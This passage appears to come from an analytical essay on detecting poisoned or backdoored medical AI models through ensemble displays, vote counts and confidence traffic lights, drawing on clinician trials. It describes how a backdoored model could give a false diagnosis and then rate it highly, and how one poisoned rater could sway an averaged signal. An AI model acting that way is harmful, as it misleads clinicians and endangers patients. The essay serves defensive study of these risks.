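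In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took 9% longer when physicians recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, or 15% longer after the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the procedure. Answering first may also reduce accuracy when the model isn't poisoned. If the 3-point advantage of seeing the AI first is real, and answering first raises accuracy by 30 points on poisoned cases (an invented figure), then answering first raises average accuracy only if more than about 9% of cases are poisoned. In the earlier radiology example, 0.2% of patients carried the trigger.

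If average accuracy were all that mattered, the hospital would let the AI answer first. The better reason to collect separate answers is that the hospital can count how often each model contradicted the others and the clinician, which helps it detect a poisoned model. It can't do this if the answers have already moved towards a joint decision. The loss of accuracy may also be smaller than 3 points, because the AI that went second in the trial had seen the physician's answer and often repeated it. A model that answered separately would give the physician more new information.

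### One consensus or several opinions on the screen?

A single consensus answer is quick to read, and some evidence supports combining opinions by formula. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites earlier research in which averages and majority votes usually did better than people who weighed several pieces of advice themselves. But a consensus answer hides dissent. If three models output "benign" and two output "cancer", the doctor sees "benign", just as if all five had agreed. If only one model is clean and the rest are poisoned, the doctor doesn't see the clean model's answer.

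Showing minority diagnoses, as MEDLEY does, keeps the uncertainty visible but adds work, and some of the extra diagnoses will be implausible. It can also make people too sceptical. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which did not study clinicians, second opinions made people less likely to follow an AI's wrong recommendations but more likely to reject correct ones. The stated source of the second opinion made no significant difference.

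Tsuchiya and Baba measured both effects with panels of one, three or five AIs. In this part of the research, 260 members of the public in Japan predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone wanted a second date. After giving an initial answer, they saw each AI's prediction with a short explanation and could change their answer. Each AI was right in 70% of cases. The table covers panels of three, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

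| Task | Kept a right answer: panel unanimously wrong | Kept a right answer: two wrong, one right | Switched to the right answer: panel unanimously right | Switched to the right answer: two right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting AI made people much more likely to stand by a correct answer. This suggests that a single clean model could help even when the other two are poisoned, provided the doctor can see its answer. The last two columns show the disadvantage of dissent. If one model of three is poisoned, its false answer could keep a doctor who has missed a tumour from accepting the other two models' correct answer. An attacker could therefore do some harm without poisoning a majority of the models.

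These effects may be somewhat overstated, because dissent arose when the AIs disagreed rather than by random assignment, and they probably disagreed more often on hard cases. The participants also had less to lose than a doctor does.

Three AIs led to better decisions than one in two of the three tasks, but five were not significantly better than one in any of them. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy, but when they split four to one, accuracy improved in every task. So a display might show a lone dissent as it is, while cases with a near-even split might go to another reader, as they do in screening programmes that use arbitration.

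A vote count can also mislead if the models aren't independent. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) advises clinicians not to treat repeated agreement as a second opinion unless the later model has re-examined the original material and added something. It also recommends passing unresolved conflicts to a clinician rather than smoothing them over. A hospital could follow this advice by displaying "four models built on two base models" next to the vote.

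Doctors may also have legal reasons to side with the majority of models. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A recorded four-to-one vote could increase that risk for a doctor who sided with the dissenting model and was wrong. But a doctor who ignored a correct dissent would also have to explain that decision.

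### A traffic light based on three models

Another trial from Lahore came closest to showing physicians an ensemble's assessment of planted errors (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half saw only the advice, while the others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

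Three models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour of the light. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered scores in the 2025 trial, but the comparison is rough because the advice came from a different model. The trial of these signals can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

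The physicians saw only the average, not the three separate ratings. Ratings of 90%, 90% and 0% give the same colour as three ratings of 60%, but in the first case a doctor would want to know why one model completely rejected the advice. As with CoDoC's averaged scores, one poisoned rater could also manipulate the average, turning a red light orange if the clean models' ratings of a false recommendation were only slightly low.

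One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model behind the advice. This did no obvious harm in the trial, because the researchers had written the errors. But if GPT-5.1 had a backdoor, it might produce a false diagnosis and then rate it highly. A hospital should exclude the model that gives the advice from the panel that checks it.

A brief search found no experiment that showed clinicians the separate answers of several models when one of them was poisoned. The Lahore design could be adapted to test this. Physicians would record their own diagnosis and then see three models' answers, either as one consensus or separately. Depending on the case, none, one or two of the models would give a planted wrong answer. The traffic-light trial tested two displays on 72 physicians, so a version with four displays would need about 144 for groups of similar size. The most useful result would be how often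 physicians side with a lone model when it is right compared with when it is poisoned, because a hospital that sends them every disagreement relies on them to tell the difference.
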